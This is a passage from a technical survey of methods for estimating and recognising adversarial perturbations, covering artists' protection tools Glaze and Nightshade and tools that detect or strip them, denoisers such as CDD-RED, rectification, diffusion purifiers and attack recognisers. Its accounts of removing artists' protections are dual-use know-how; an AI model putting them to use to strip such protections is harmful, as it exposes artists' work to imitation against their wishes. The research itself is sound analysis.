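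Glaze tries to hide an artist's style. It first makes a version of the artwork x in a different style T, written Ω(x, T). Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, who include Glaze's developers, give the problem it then solves as

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖₂ subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < p.

E is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into features. The default limit p is 0.07 on the LPIPS scale of visual difference. Nightshade targets subjects instead of styles. For example, it might shift the features of a dog picture towards those of a cat, so that a generator trained on enough such pictures learns a distorted concept of "dog". Both programs compute a new δ for each picture, so averaging does not apply directly.

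In *GLEAN*, Kim and Woo (2024) try to estimate the perturbation that Glaze adds. They report that it looks like ripples in flat areas, and conjecture that the ripples come from the look of thick oil paint at the ends of brushstrokes. If they are right, the perturbation resembles image content. But the ripples are also regular, and Kim and Woo trained a small network to recognise them and output an estimate of δ. They trained it on 100,000 AI-generated pictures protected with different versions and strengths of Glaze.

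They tested GLEAN on works by three historical artists. The protected picture's PSNR is the zero estimate's score, so the gain over it shows how much of the error GLEAN removed. Twenty volunteers compared imitations from generators trained on the original, protected and GLEAN-processed pictures, and the last two columns show how their preferences were split.

| Artist | PSNR, protected | PSNR after GLEAN | Error remaining | Preferred, protected | Preferred, after GLEAN |
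|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doré | 31.56 dB | 34.71 dB | 70% | 20% | 36% |
| Rembrandt | 35.43 dB | 37.43 dB | 79% | 16% | 43% |
| Van Gogh | 32.65 dB | 33.98 dB | 86% | 9% | 40% |

The remaining error is measured relative to the length of δ. An error of 70% means that the estimate's cosine with δ is at least 0.71, and an error of 86% guarantees only 0.51. Even these rough estimates weakened the protection considerably. For Van Gogh, the network removed only 14% of the error, but preferences for the imitations rose from 9% to 40%, not far below the 51% for imitations based on the originals. The exact shares are unreliable because there were only 20 volunteers and five prompts, but preferences for the imitations rose for all three artists.

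PSNR doesn't show whether the remaining error is leftover perturbation or lost artwork. Some of it must be lost artwork, because Kim and Woo found that their estimates of the perturbation sometimes included wrinkles and paint patterns from the original picture. Training on AI-generated art, which can differ from human brushwork, may have contributed to this.

#### IMPRESS and the replies from Glaze's developers

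IMPRESS, a method by Cao and co-authors, relies on the observation that an autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it) changes protected pictures more than clean ones. It searches for a nearby picture that the autoencoder changes less, without explicitly estimating δ. Shan and colleagues tested IMPRESS with Cao and co-authors' code and disputed its success. Generators trained on works processed with IMPRESS by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, produced imitations with many visible faults. The original tests had used painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator already knew, so a good imitation was weak evidence that IMPRESS had recovered anything.

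Shan's group also found that IMPRESS did poorly on smooth styles, which they tested with works by Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, and that it blurred clean pictures by removing texture. A perturbation stands out most clearly against a flat area, but so do small faults in the reconstruction, and Shan and colleagues suggest that restoring a smooth surface requires great precision. Their evidence consists of example pictures from a few artists, and as Glaze's developers they have an interest in the outcome. They also criticised a common automatic score that checks whether an imitation belongs to the right genre, because even a very bad cubist picture counts as cubist.

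Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) were harsher about several protection tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They found that simple, widely available image processing was enough to undermine the tools, which gave artists "a false sense of security". In a note on the paper, Glaze's developers accepted that the researchers' code produced better pictures than their own first attempt to reproduce the attack, but said that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. The pictures Kim and Woo used to train GLEAN included some protected with version 2.1.

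#### What LightShed detected

Anyone can run the protection programs Glaze and Nightshade on any picture and collect examples of what they add. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained *LightShed* on such examples, and it detected 99.98% of Nightshade-protected pictures with no false alarms on clean ones. They also report that one model can recognise several kinds of protection and that LightShed removes the perturbations it finds.

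LightShed's autoencoder takes in a picture and outputs an estimate of the perturbation. LightShed then computes the entropy of that estimate, a measure of how varied its values are. A nearly blank estimate has an entropy close to zero, and LightShed flags the picture as protected if the entropy exceeds about 0.07. To clean a flagged picture, LightShed subtracts the estimate from it. The 99.98% therefore measures detection, and an estimate could be far from δ and still be varied enough for LightShed to flag the picture. Martin and colleagues describe the estimates as highly faithful but do not report the distance between estimated and true perturbations.

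They ran LightShed on 288 test pictures of their own, 48 for each of six kinds of noise. Each test picture combined one clean picture with one kind of noise, faded to one of eight strengths and confined by one of six masks.

| Noise added to the clean picture | Flagged by LightShed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, pixel by pixel | 77.1% |
| Gaussian, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Gaussian, enlarged fourfold | 0% |
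| From Glaze | 50.0% |
| From Nightshade | 93.8% |
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |

Martin and colleagues describe the last three rows as detection rates for the protection programs. But the pictures were masked and faded composites, so the 50% doesn't mean that LightShed misses half of all Glaze-protected artworks. The researchers attribute LightShed's failure on the coarse noise to its training, which covered Glaze and Nightshade but nothing like enlarged Gaussian noise. Training can't be the whole explanation, because pixel-by-pixel Gaussian noise wasn't a protective perturbation either, and LightShed flagged it more often than Glaze's perturbations. LightShed may respond partly to fine grain in general.

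#### Do these perturbations have a low-dimensional structure?

Martin and colleagues write that existing protections tend to occupy "a relatively low-dimensional, structured subspace of possible perturbations". If true, this would be important, because when two signals come from known subspaces, there may be only one way to split their sum. But they infer this from LightShed's success and do not measure the dimension. LightShed could succeed without such a subspace, since a network can learn to recognise a curved set of perturbations that does not fit into any low-dimensional subspace, and it can detect an attack from a single telltale feature.

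They also argue that the perturbations follow the picture's own geometry, but their evidence is mixed. In one test, they blacked out a small window of the clean picture, measured the average difference from the protected picture, and repeated this across the whole image. Inside the window, the difference is the brightness of the protected picture, which is much larger than the perturbation, so the resulting maps mainly show where the picture is bright. This would explain why the maps for Glaze, Nightshade and both together looked so similar, and they acknowledge that lighting dominates on smooth objects.

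The paper's frequency analysis compares the strength of each frequency component before and after protection, on a logarithmic scale, and finds changes along the same directions as the picture's main edges. Random noise would produce a similar result, because it barely alters the logarithm of a strong component but considerably changes that of a weak one, so the map of differences takes on the shape of the picture's own spectrum. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would show whether the changes reflect the perturbation's own structure or only this effect. The low-frequency results are also unclear, since for one drawing of a cube the paper describes both a loss of strength near zero frequency and a sharp rise there.

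Another analysis gives clearer evidence that the perturbation depends on the picture. Martin's group made clean, Glazed, Nightshaded and doubly protected versions of nine pictures and compared LightShed's internal responses to all 36. The responses grouped mainly by picture. Within each group, the clean and Nightshaded versions separated, while the Glazed and doubly protected ones overlapped. LightShed evidently responds to both the picture and the type of protection, which fits a perturbation that varies with the picture but keeps a recognisable pattern.

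It is still unclear whether protection tools can remove that pattern. According to researchers cited by Fast Company Middle East, perturbations would have to be far more random to escape tools like LightShed, but that much randomness could make pictures unrecognisable. The coarse noise in Martin's test escaped without being more random, but nothing suggests that it would protect an artwork, and LightShed's makers could add examples of it to the training data. Glaze's front page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, announces version 2.2 and describes version 2.1 as resisting "a new attack", but does not mention LightShed.

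## Networks trained to estimate the perturbation

A neural network can learn to separate perturbations from images by training on pairs (x', x), where x' is an attacked image and x is the clean original. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its reconstruction x̂ closer to x, and the trained network needs only x'. Nicholson and Emanuele's JPEG reconstructions involve no training, so they cannot use anything specific to attacks. Souri and colleagues train a network mainly to supply residuals to an attack recogniser, as AdvEst does for speech. Gong and colleagues make estimating the perturbation the goal, and their CDD-RED (class-discriminative denoising for reverse engineering of deceptions) has the most detailed published tests.

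### How CDD-RED learns

CDD-RED uses DnCNN, a standard convolutional network for removing noise from images. For each training pair, it minimises

‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ[CE(f̂(x̂), f̂(x)) + CE(f̂(x + δ̂), f̂(x'))].

The first term is the pixel loss, the sum of absolute differences between the reconstruction and the clean image. The expression in brackets is the prediction-alignment loss. Here f̂ is a classifier whose weights stay fixed during training, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when f̂ confidently gives the two images being compared the same label. Gong's group used VGG19, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, as f̂ and set the weight λ to 0.025.

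They compared CDD-RED with two other ways of training the same network. "Denoising only" minimises just the pixel loss. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and co-authors published in 2020, adds a loss term that trains the network to produce an x̂ the classifier labels correctly, but has no term for x + δ̂.

Training also includes altered copies of the pairs. Cropping and padding cuts away part of an image and fills the gap, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Both operations move or replace pixel values without blending them. If the same operation t is applied to both images of a pair, t(x') − t(x) is still the perturbation, rearranged as the images were. Gong and colleagues avoided blurring and recolouring, which would interfere with the pixel values that the network has to recover. In the alignment loss, they kept only copies whose alteration did not change the classifier's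 label for either image. Using every copy raised the average pixel error from 13.04 to 15.52.

The training data came from three attacks (PGD, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner) on five ImageNet networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16, VGG19 and InceptionV3). Each of the 15 combinations supplied 3,000 successful attacks, and the researchers split the resulting 45,000 into 37,500 for training and 7,500 for validation. The PGD budgets ranged from 1/255 to just under 40/255 and the FGSM budgets from 1/255 to just under 20/255. The test set had another 28,000 attacked images from the same combinations.

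### Why the lowest pixel error restored the fewest labels

In the table, pixel error is the average Euclidean distance between x̂ and x. Clean alignment is prediction alignment for x̂, and adversarial alignment is the same measure for x + δ̂.

| Method | Pixel error | Clean alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 9.32 | 42.80% | 71.97% |
| Denoised smoothing | 19.19 | 86.64% | 72.47% |
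| CDD-RED | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |

Training on denoising alone produced the reconstructions closest to the clean images, but the classifier mislabelled more than half of them. Pixel loss measures the size of an error but not its direction, which mostly determines the label.

Suppose the correct label leads by 10 points on the clean photograph and the attack shifts the scores by 40, so the correct label trails by 30. If the scores change linearly along the line from x to x', more than a quarter of δ is enough to change the label. A reconstruction that keeps 30% of δ and is otherwise perfect has an error of 0.3 times the length of δ, but the correct label still trails by 2 points. Another reconstruction might remove all of δ but lose some texture, with an error of 0.6 times the length of δ. If the lost texture barely affects the scores, the correct label leads by about 10 points.

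The same example shows how the denoising-only method could score higher on adversarial alignment than on clean alignment. If x̂ keeps 30% of δ, then x + δ̂ contains the other 70%, well over the quarter needed to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the method's adversarial alignment was 92.55% and its clean alignment was 9.90%.

Changing λ shows the trade-off within CDD-RED itself.

| λ | Pixel error | Clean alignment | Adversarial alignment |
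|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.92 | 47.61% | 73.37% |
| 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% | 78.25% |
| 0.025 | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| 0.05 | 14.85 | 85.56% | 79.94% |

Even a small weight λ on the alignment loss restores many more labels, but it also increases the pixel error. Raising λ above 0.025 increases the error further without restoring more labels. With λ = 0, the method differs from plain denoising only in using the altered training copies, and it does better on all three measures, so the copies help even without the classifier.

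When Gong's group replaced VGG19 with a ResNet50 trained to resist attacks, the pixel error fell to 10.09, but clean alignment also fell, to 57.88%. They attribute the drop in alignment to the robust network's lower accuracy on ordinary images. Another likely reason is that a robust network's output changes little under small perturbations, so the alignment loss barely penalises a reconstruction that still contains part of δ.

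Denoised smoothing restored slightly more labels than CDD-RED, but its estimates of the perturbation were worse. Gong and colleagues measured the distance between the classifier's raw scores for x + δ̂ and for x', which averaged 150.02 for denoised smoothing, 115.09 for denoising only and 78.21 for CDD-RED. CDD-RED's estimates therefore came closest to reproducing the strength of the attack's effect as well as the label. When the perturbations were computed against ResNet50, CDD-RED's estimates of them also fooled ResNet18 in 77.5% of cases and InceptionV3 in 90%, compared with 66.5% and 86% for denoising only.

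### Does CDD-RED beat the zero estimate?

Gong and colleagues do not compare CDD-RED's pixel error with that of the zero estimate. They also do not report the average length of δ for the main test, so readers cannot make the comparison there, but they can do some simple arithmetic with the other tests.

In the appendix's PGD test, CDD-RED had an average error of 11.73, which is 57% of the 20.60 error from estimating zero perturbation. If these averages are typical of a single image, the cosine between the estimated and true perturbations is at least 0.82. Clean alignment was 83.20% and adversarial alignment was 97.40%.

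The caption says these images come from CIFAR-10, which must be a mistake. In CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 colour images, a perturbation of length 20.60 would change each value by about 95 grey levels, more than twice the largest PGD budget in the training data. In a 224-by-224 image, the change would be about 13.5 levels, which is plausible. If the images are that size, the reconstructions have an RMS error of 7.7 grey levels, or a PSNR of about 30.4 dB. This error would be much larger than a 2/255 perturbation, and CDD-RED's success here depends on perturbations that are large by the usual standards.

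The CIFAR-10 test used the network trained on ImageNet, with no further training. CDD-RED's error of 1.52 was only slightly below the perturbations' maximum possible length, 1.74. However, PGD rarely changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, so its perturbations are usually shorter than that. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, also ran PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their perturbations had average lengths between 1.08 and 1.15. If Gong's perturbations were about as long, assuming no perturbation at all would have given a smaller error than CDD-RED and a slightly larger one than denoising only, whose error was 0.94. CDD-RED nevertheless restored 71.80% of labels, and its estimates reproduced the attacker's label in 99.55% of cases.

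These alignment scores are compatible with a large pixel error. Since x + δ̂ equals x' minus the reconstruction's error, it keeps the attacker's label as long as subtracting that error does not move x' across the decision boundary. An error made up of lost detail in fur or grass can have a larger norm than δ without changing the label.

### Attacks missing from the training data

CDD-RED learns from the attacks in its training set, and a real attacker may use another. Gong and colleagues tested several.

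| Attack | Pixel error | Clean alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 8.81 | 94.58% | 88.39% |
| Feature Attack | 7.99 | 93.25% | 63.48% |
| Wasserstein attack | 11.66 | 97.50% | 37.50% |
| PGD on smoothed classifiers | 15.89 | 76.10% | 61.54% |
| Adaptive PGD | 12.24 | 36.29% | 57.11% |

CDD-RED handled AutoAttack well, even though half of the targeted networks were new to it. This is a fairly mild test, because AutoAttack limits each pixel's change much as the PGD and FGSM attacks used in training do. Feature Attack makes a network's internal responses to one image resemble its responses to another. CDD-RED's estimates of these perturbations reproduced the attacker's label less often, but still far more often than estimates from denoising only (26.97%) or denoised smoothing (35.84%).

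The Wasserstein attack measures a perturbation by how far it moves brightness across the picture. CDD-RED restored the correct label for almost every image attacked this way, but its estimated perturbations reproduced the attacker's label for only three in eight. Gong and colleagues call the attack harder because of lower clean alignment (the share of correct labels restored), but their figures show that adversarial alignment (the share of the attacker's labels reproduced) is low instead. One possible explanation is that the attack stops just past the decision boundary. If changing the label takes nine tenths of the perturbation δ, a network that removes four fifths of δ restores the correct label, but the four fifths it estimated are too weak to fool the classifier.

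A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over copies of an image with random noise added. An attack on one has to work despite that noise, which here had a standard deviation of 64 grey levels. In this case, denoising only scored 68.13% and 58.24%, and CDD-RED did only slightly better.

The hardest test was an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the estimator and runs PGD on the estimator and classifier together, with a budget of 20/255. CDD-RED's clean alignment dropped to 36.29%, still above denoising only (33.20%) and denoised smoothing (27.27%), but its pixel error was slightly lower than in the main test. The attack can succeed without a large reconstruction error, as long as the error pushes the classifier towards a wrong label.

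An estimator may also receive unattacked images. Gong's group mixed equal numbers of attacked, clean and randomly noisy images, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier labelled 63.08% of the mixture correctly before CDD-RED was applied and 89.11% afterwards. Although the training data contained neither clean inputs nor random noise, the network does not seem to estimate harmful perturbations in images that were not attacked.

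### Attacking back towards the correct label

An analyst can attack x' again, aiming at the correct label, instead of training a network. In Gong's tests with PGD, this restored up to 99.8% of labels but moved the images further from the originals. The distances from the originals also roughly indicate the direction in which the images moved.

With a budget of 10/255 for the second attack, the average distance from the clean images rose from 20.60 to 22.67. If the second perturbation is perpendicular to the first, its length is √(22.67² − 20.60²) = 9.5, or about 6 grey levels per value in a 224-by-224 image. The same calculation for the 20-step attack at 20/255 gives 12 levels. In both cases the second perturbation would have about 60% of its maximum possible length, close to the 62% in two of Yuezhang and Wei's three PGD tests. The distances are therefore consistent with a second perturbation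 that is almost unrelated to the first. Even if the 10/255 attack had used its full budget at every value, the cosine between the estimated and true perturbations could hardly exceed 0.23.

This procedure needs the correct label, which the analyst normally doesn't know. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, instead attack x' just until its label changes and take the new label as the correct one. This method, which they call rectification, needs the victim classifier's gradients but no training. It changes the label of any input, so it assumes that the input is an attacked image.

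For a linear classifier with two labels, they show why this should work. The shortest successful perturbation runs perpendicular to the decision boundary and stops just beyond it. The gradient there gives the direction back to the boundary, so a tiny step that way recovers the correct label. The step gives the direction of δ but not its length, because the label doesn't depend on how far the original was from the boundary.

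If a perturbation does not take the shortest path across the decision boundary, an analyst also cannot recover its direction from the shortest path back. Suppose a classifier uses only the first of two pixels and changes its label when that pixel crosses 0.50. An attacker moves a picture from (0.40, 0.80) to (0.51, 0.50), a perturbation of (0.11, −0.30). The shortest path back lowers the first pixel by just over 0.01. This restores the correct label but gives the analyst no sign that the second pixel changed.

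Morimoto and colleagues tested seven attacks on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 attacked images for each attack and dataset, and restored at least 91% of the labels in every case. The table gives six of their ImageNet results. The second attack, BIM, is PGD without the random start. JSMA changes the pixels that most affect the scores, LocalSearch changes a few pixels using only the classifier's scores, and HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's labels.

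| First attack | Length of δ | Length of second perturbation | Cosine of estimate with δ | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.184 | 0.0084 | 0.324 | 91.9% |
| BIM | 0.235 | 0.0010 | 0.619 | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.154 | 0.0080 | 0.476 | 99.2% |
| JSMA | 1.243 | 0.0014 | 0.006 | 99.8% |
| LocalSearch | 6.369 | 0.0026 | 0.001 | 98.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 23.074 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 100% |

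These second perturbations are far too short to be accurate estimates of δ. In every row, the error is at least 97% of the length of δ. For the last three attacks, their direction is also almost unrelated to that of δ, yet they restore nearly all the original labels.

For some attacks, though, the estimated direction is surprisingly accurate. When DeepFool attacked Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, the cosine was 0.978. An analyst who also knew the length of δ could scale this estimate to leave an error of only 21%. On ImageNet the cosine was 0.842, which would leave 54%, slightly less than CDD-RED left in its PGD test. Both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for a short Euclidean path across the boundary, so it makes sense that DeepFool can approximate the direction of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation. The analyst would have to know the victim classifier and guess the length of δ correctly.

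Many of the perturbations were also much smaller than usual. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the average BIM perturbation on ImageNet changes each value by about 0.15 of a grey level, too little for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. The attacked images lay so close to the classifier's decision boundary that random noise could often restore their labels. Morimoto's group made 25 noisy copies of each image, with noise of Euclidean length 1, and took the most common label. This restored the labels of 98.8% of the BIM images on ImageNet without any information about δ, but only 26.6% of the LocalSearch images.

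Rectification did worse on targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should give. The researchers ranked labels by the classifier's scores for the clean image and aimed attacks at those in second to fifth place. With FGSM as both the first and second attack on ImageNet, the method restored 91.7% of labels when the target was in second place, 39.0% for third place and 15.6% for fifth. The average length of δ grew from 2.35 for second place to 23.60 for fifth. BIM attacks stayed short, and the method restored 89.1% of their labels even for fifth place.

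Morimoto and colleagues say the failures can occur because another label's region lies between the attacked image and the original, or because the gradient points the wrong way. An attacker who wants a ptarmigan classified as a shower curtain has probably chosen a label ranked far below fifth, so rectification may be unreliable for the kind of attack whose purpose an analyst would most like to know.

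The method also restored at least 97.9% of labels for recordings of ten spoken commands, under five attacks with access to the classifier's internals. These figures cover untargeted attacks. It is unclear how closely the second perturbations retraced the first without the cosines for sound.

### Flow and diffusion models

Nobody appears to have published a diffusion or flow model in 2025 or 2026 that is designed to estimate δ and evaluated directly against the true δ. Some recent purification methods do produce an estimate, δ̂, as a by-product. Where researchers report the distance between the purified and clean images, that distance is also the error of δ̂.

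Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, come closest to training a perturbation estimator. They use flow matching, which teaches a network to move one collection of images into another. For each pair, they choose a point on the straight line from the attacked image to the clean one,

x_t = (1 − t)x' + tx = x + (1 − t)δ,

with t between 0 and 1. The network receives x_t and t, and minimises the squared difference between its output and x − x'. That target is −δ, so the network learns to estimate the whole perturbation from images that contain all, some or almost none of it. To purify an image, FlowPure follows the network's output from x' in a series of small steps.

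Collaert's group measure purification by the classifier's accuracy, so their results do not show how close the total movement comes to −δ. On CIFAR-10, a version of their purifier, FlowPure, trained on PGD raised accuracy on PGD images from 0.04% to 92.23%. In Gong's test, denoising only, which also aims at pixel accuracy, restored just 9.90% of CIFAR-10 labels. The comparison is loose, because FlowPure was trained on CIFAR-10 and on attacks against the same classifier, while Gong's network was trained on ImageNet. But it suggests that a pixel loss can work much better when the training data closely match the attack. On CIFAR-100, FlowPure reached only 52.90% accuracy. Under DiffHammer, an adaptive attack that uses the purifier's gradients, FlowPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 1.17%.

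*FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a network to go directly from x' to x encourages "lazy learning", because the two are so close that the network can achieve a small pixel error while preserving much of the attack. Gong's group had the same problem with denoising only. FMVP, which purifies video, replaces a random 40% to 80% of the values with noise during training and makes the network fill them in. In the paper's tests, masking raised average accuracy under PGD from 79% to 84%. This fits the explanation, but the paper did not measure how much of δ the network trained without masking kept.

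Masking is a poor way to estimate δ, because detail that the network fails to fill in correctly ends up in the residual. With attacks at 8/255, the PGD-trained version of FMVP reached a PSNR of 29.64 dB on one video collection and 29.55 dB on another. The attacked videos must have a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Estimating δ as zero would therefore have been more accurate, although FMVP restored 84% and 91% of the labels.

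Yuezhang and Wei found the same thing more directly with diffusion models, which purify an attacked image by adding random noise and then removing it in steps. They measured the distance to the clean CIFAR-10 image before and after purification. "Reverse only" purification skips adding noise, and DDIM removes the noise without further randomness.

| Version | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
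| DDPM (standard) | 1.077 | 3.641 |
| Reverse only | 1.149 | 3.078 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 |

Purification increased the distance from the clean image by a factor of 3.4 with DDPM and 2.6 with DDIM. If the reconstruction error is unrelated to the perturbation δ, the cosine between δ and the residual is about 0.28 for DDPM and 0.36 for DDIM. Purification also increased the distance on ImageNet, with several other attacks, and when the perturbation was random noise.

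Much of the error comes from randomness in the model. Yuezhang and Wei purified the same image repeatedly with different random numbers, and the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of only 0.22. They estimate that this randomness affects the output about 170 times as much as small changes in the input do. When they fixed the random numbers, a cluster of slightly different inputs shrank from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. This shrinking helps explain why the model resists attacks, but the inputs moved towards a point other than the clean image.

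## Recognising the attack from an imperfect estimate

An analyst who cannot recover the perturbation δ exactly may still be able to identify the algorithm that produced it. Researchers usually test this by training several copies of one classifier, the recogniser, to identify the attack. One copy receives the perturbed signal x', another the true perturbation δ, and another an estimate δ̂. Suppose their accuracies are 60%, 100% and 90%. The original signal then obscures enough of the perturbation to lower accuracy by 40 points, and using the estimate restores 30 of them, or three quarters.

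The estimator computes δ̂ from x', so δ̂ can't contain more information about the attack than x' does. The estimator only makes that information easier for the recogniser to learn from. The size of the gap therefore depends on the recogniser, its training data and even its random starting weights. When Nicholson and Emanuele trained the same network on perturbed images four times, with new starting weights each time, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.62 points, compared with 0.15 for true perturbations.

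### REDRL's four losses

Souri and colleagues gave their recogniser six possible answers: PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini-Wagner, adversarial patch and clean. They attacked four networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. In their method, REDRL, a network G turns x' into a reconstruction x̂, and the recogniser receives the residual x' − x̂ together with x'. G has no direct connection from input to output, which might let the perturbation pass straight through. Both networks train together to minimise

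L_AC + 0.01 L_R + 0.1 L_F + L_IC.

- L_R, the pixel loss, is the L1 distance between x̂ and x.
- L_F, the feature loss, compares the internal responses of VGG16 to x̂ and x.
- L_IC, the image-classification loss, is small when a fixed classifier gives x̂ the same label as x.
- L_AC, the recognition loss, is small when the recogniser names the right attack.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the columns for δ and the estimate, the recogniser also received x'.

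| Class | Tiny ImageNet: x' | δ | Estimate | CIFAR-10: x' | δ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.5 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD | 88.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 53.2 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 56.2 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 98.6 | 96.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 24.2 | 92.7 | 57.7 | 33.4 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| Patch | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 58.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
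| All | 59.4 | 95.7 | 85.5 | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |

The estimate closed the whole gap on CIFAR-10 and 72% of it on Tiny ImageNet. Souri's group attribute the difference to the greater variety of Tiny ImageNet's photographs, which makes clean images harder to reconstruct. The true perturbation also has an unfair advantage on clean images because it is zero everywhere in them.

### Is REDRL's residual a faithful estimate?

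The recognition loss trains G as well as the recogniser, so G could learn to add a faint mark to each reconstruction, such as fine stripes for DeepFool and dots for PGD. Subtracting x̂ from x' would put the mark into the residual, where the recogniser could use it. A mark of a tenth of a grey level would hardly affect the pixel loss. G would itself have to recognise the attack to choose the right mark, so a high score would show that x' contains enough information to identify the attack, but not that the residual resembles δ. Nothing in the results suggests that G does this, but a recognition score can't rule it out.

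On Tiny ImageNet, the recogniser identified DeepFool more often from the estimate (75.3%) than from the true perturbation (64.0%), although a noisy copy of δ shouldn't be easier to recognise than δ itself. The recogniser may have labelled doubtful cases "DeepFool" more often when given the estimate. That would fit the results for the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which also looks for short perturbations and was identified 96.4% of the time from the true perturbation but only 66.3% from the estimate.

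An experiment with fewer losses supports this explanation. Without the image-classification loss, REDRL recognised 93.8% of DeepFool images on Tiny ImageNet, but only 60.2% and 43.0% for the two Carlini-Wagner attacks. Adding the loss lowered the DeepFool score to 75.3%, but raised the Carlini-Wagner scores to 66.3% and 57.7% and overall accuracy from 82.7% to 85.6%. The DeepFool result is therefore weak evidence against the residual.

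The labels given to the reconstructed images are more informative. ResNet50 correctly classified 65.1% of clean Tiny ImageNet photographs, 0.3% after a PGD attack and 37.8% after REDRL reconstructed the attacked images. Reconstructing clean photographs left accuracy at 65.1%, so accuracy on the attacked images probably stayed lower because G left part of the perturbation in place, not because it destroyed important detail. The recogniser still identified 99.9% of the PGD images.

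### Recognition from JPEG residuals

JPEG compression has no trained parts, so its residual can't contain a signal learned to help the recogniser. Nicholson and Emanuele used a ResNet50 to classify these residuals, without x', into 17 combinations of attack and perturbation budget. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The photographs came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and they kept only attacks that had fooled the victim network.

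| Input | Accuracy | Standard deviation over four training runs |
|---|---|---|
| x' | 54.84% | 15.62 |
| Compressed-sensing residual | 55.39% | 1.87 |
| JPEG residual, quality 25 | 84.49% | 1.46 |
| JPEG residual, quality 75 | 85.05% | 0.83 |
| True δ | 99.4% | 0.15 |

The better JPEG residual closed 68% of the gap, and the compressed-sensing residual closed almost none. Both methods remove too much detail from the photograph, and that detail ends up in their residuals. Recognition was almost equally accurate at JPEG quality 25 and quality 75, even though JPEG discards much more detail at quality 25, which should make the residual a worse copy of δ.

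Nicholson and Emanuele also looked for shortcuts the recogniser might be using. If PGD usually turned a fish into an aeroplane and Square turned it into a truck, the recogniser might be identifying the wrong label instead of the attack. But the two attacks tended to produce the same wrong labels. Plots of two measures of image quality also showed no obvious clusters by attack.

Most errors occurred at small budgets, and PGD with an L2 limit was particularly hard to recognise. Its budgets ran from 0.25 to 2, which, if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour photograph, would change each value by only 0.16 to 1.3 grey levels. The L-infinity budgets ran from 1 to 8 levels, so the L2 attacks may have been harder to recognise mainly because they were smaller.

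The researchers then added L2 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Accuracy fell to 72.11% with JPEG residuals but stayed at 97.18% with true perturbations. Part of the fall may come from the closer spacing of the budgets, since mistaking a budget of 0.25 for one of 0.3 counts as an error even if the recogniser identifies the right algorithm. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest estimating the budget as a continuous number instead. They didn't test adaptive attacks, or attacks missing from the recogniser's list.

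### Recognising attacks on speech

In *AdvEst*, Joshi and colleagues studied attacks on a network that identifies which of a known group of people is speaking. They found that existing speech denoisers did not transfer easily to this task. Those denoisers and their loss functions are optimised for environmental noise, such as traffic, which is very different from an adversarial perturbation.

After trying several alternatives, they chose a conditional GAN. Its generator turns an attacked recording into an estimate of the clean one. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these estimates from real clean recordings, while the generator learns to produce estimates that the discriminator classifies as real. Another loss compares the frequency content of the estimated and clean recordings at several time resolutions. The discriminator may help because it can penalise faint traces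 of the attack that would barely change an ordinary loss.

Joshi's group trained this estimator separately from the recogniser and compared four combinations of training and test inputs. They also tested whether the system could tell an unknown attack from known ones, using FGSM and PGD as the known attacks and leaving Carlini-Wagner attacks out of the training data. The last two columns give the equal error rate (50% for guessing), which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common.

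| Trained on | Tested on | Attack named correctly | Unknown-attack error, attacks only | Unknown-attack error, clean speech included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x' | x' | 92.23% | 21.36% | 42.86% |
| δ | δ | 96.26% | 17.04% | 39.43% |
| δ̂ | δ̂ | 90.79% | 20.75% | 41.45% |
| δ | δ̂ | 96.30% | 9.06% | 37.99% |

The 96.30% is better evidence for the estimates than REDRL's scores are. Here the recogniser learned only from true perturbations and then worked equally well on estimates, so the estimates must share the features it uses. The two networks could not have developed a hidden mark that one adds and the other detects. When the recogniser was also trained on estimates, it did worse than with x'. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimates are less accurate than the true perturbations, but it is still odd that training on estimates made the recogniser worse at recognising them.

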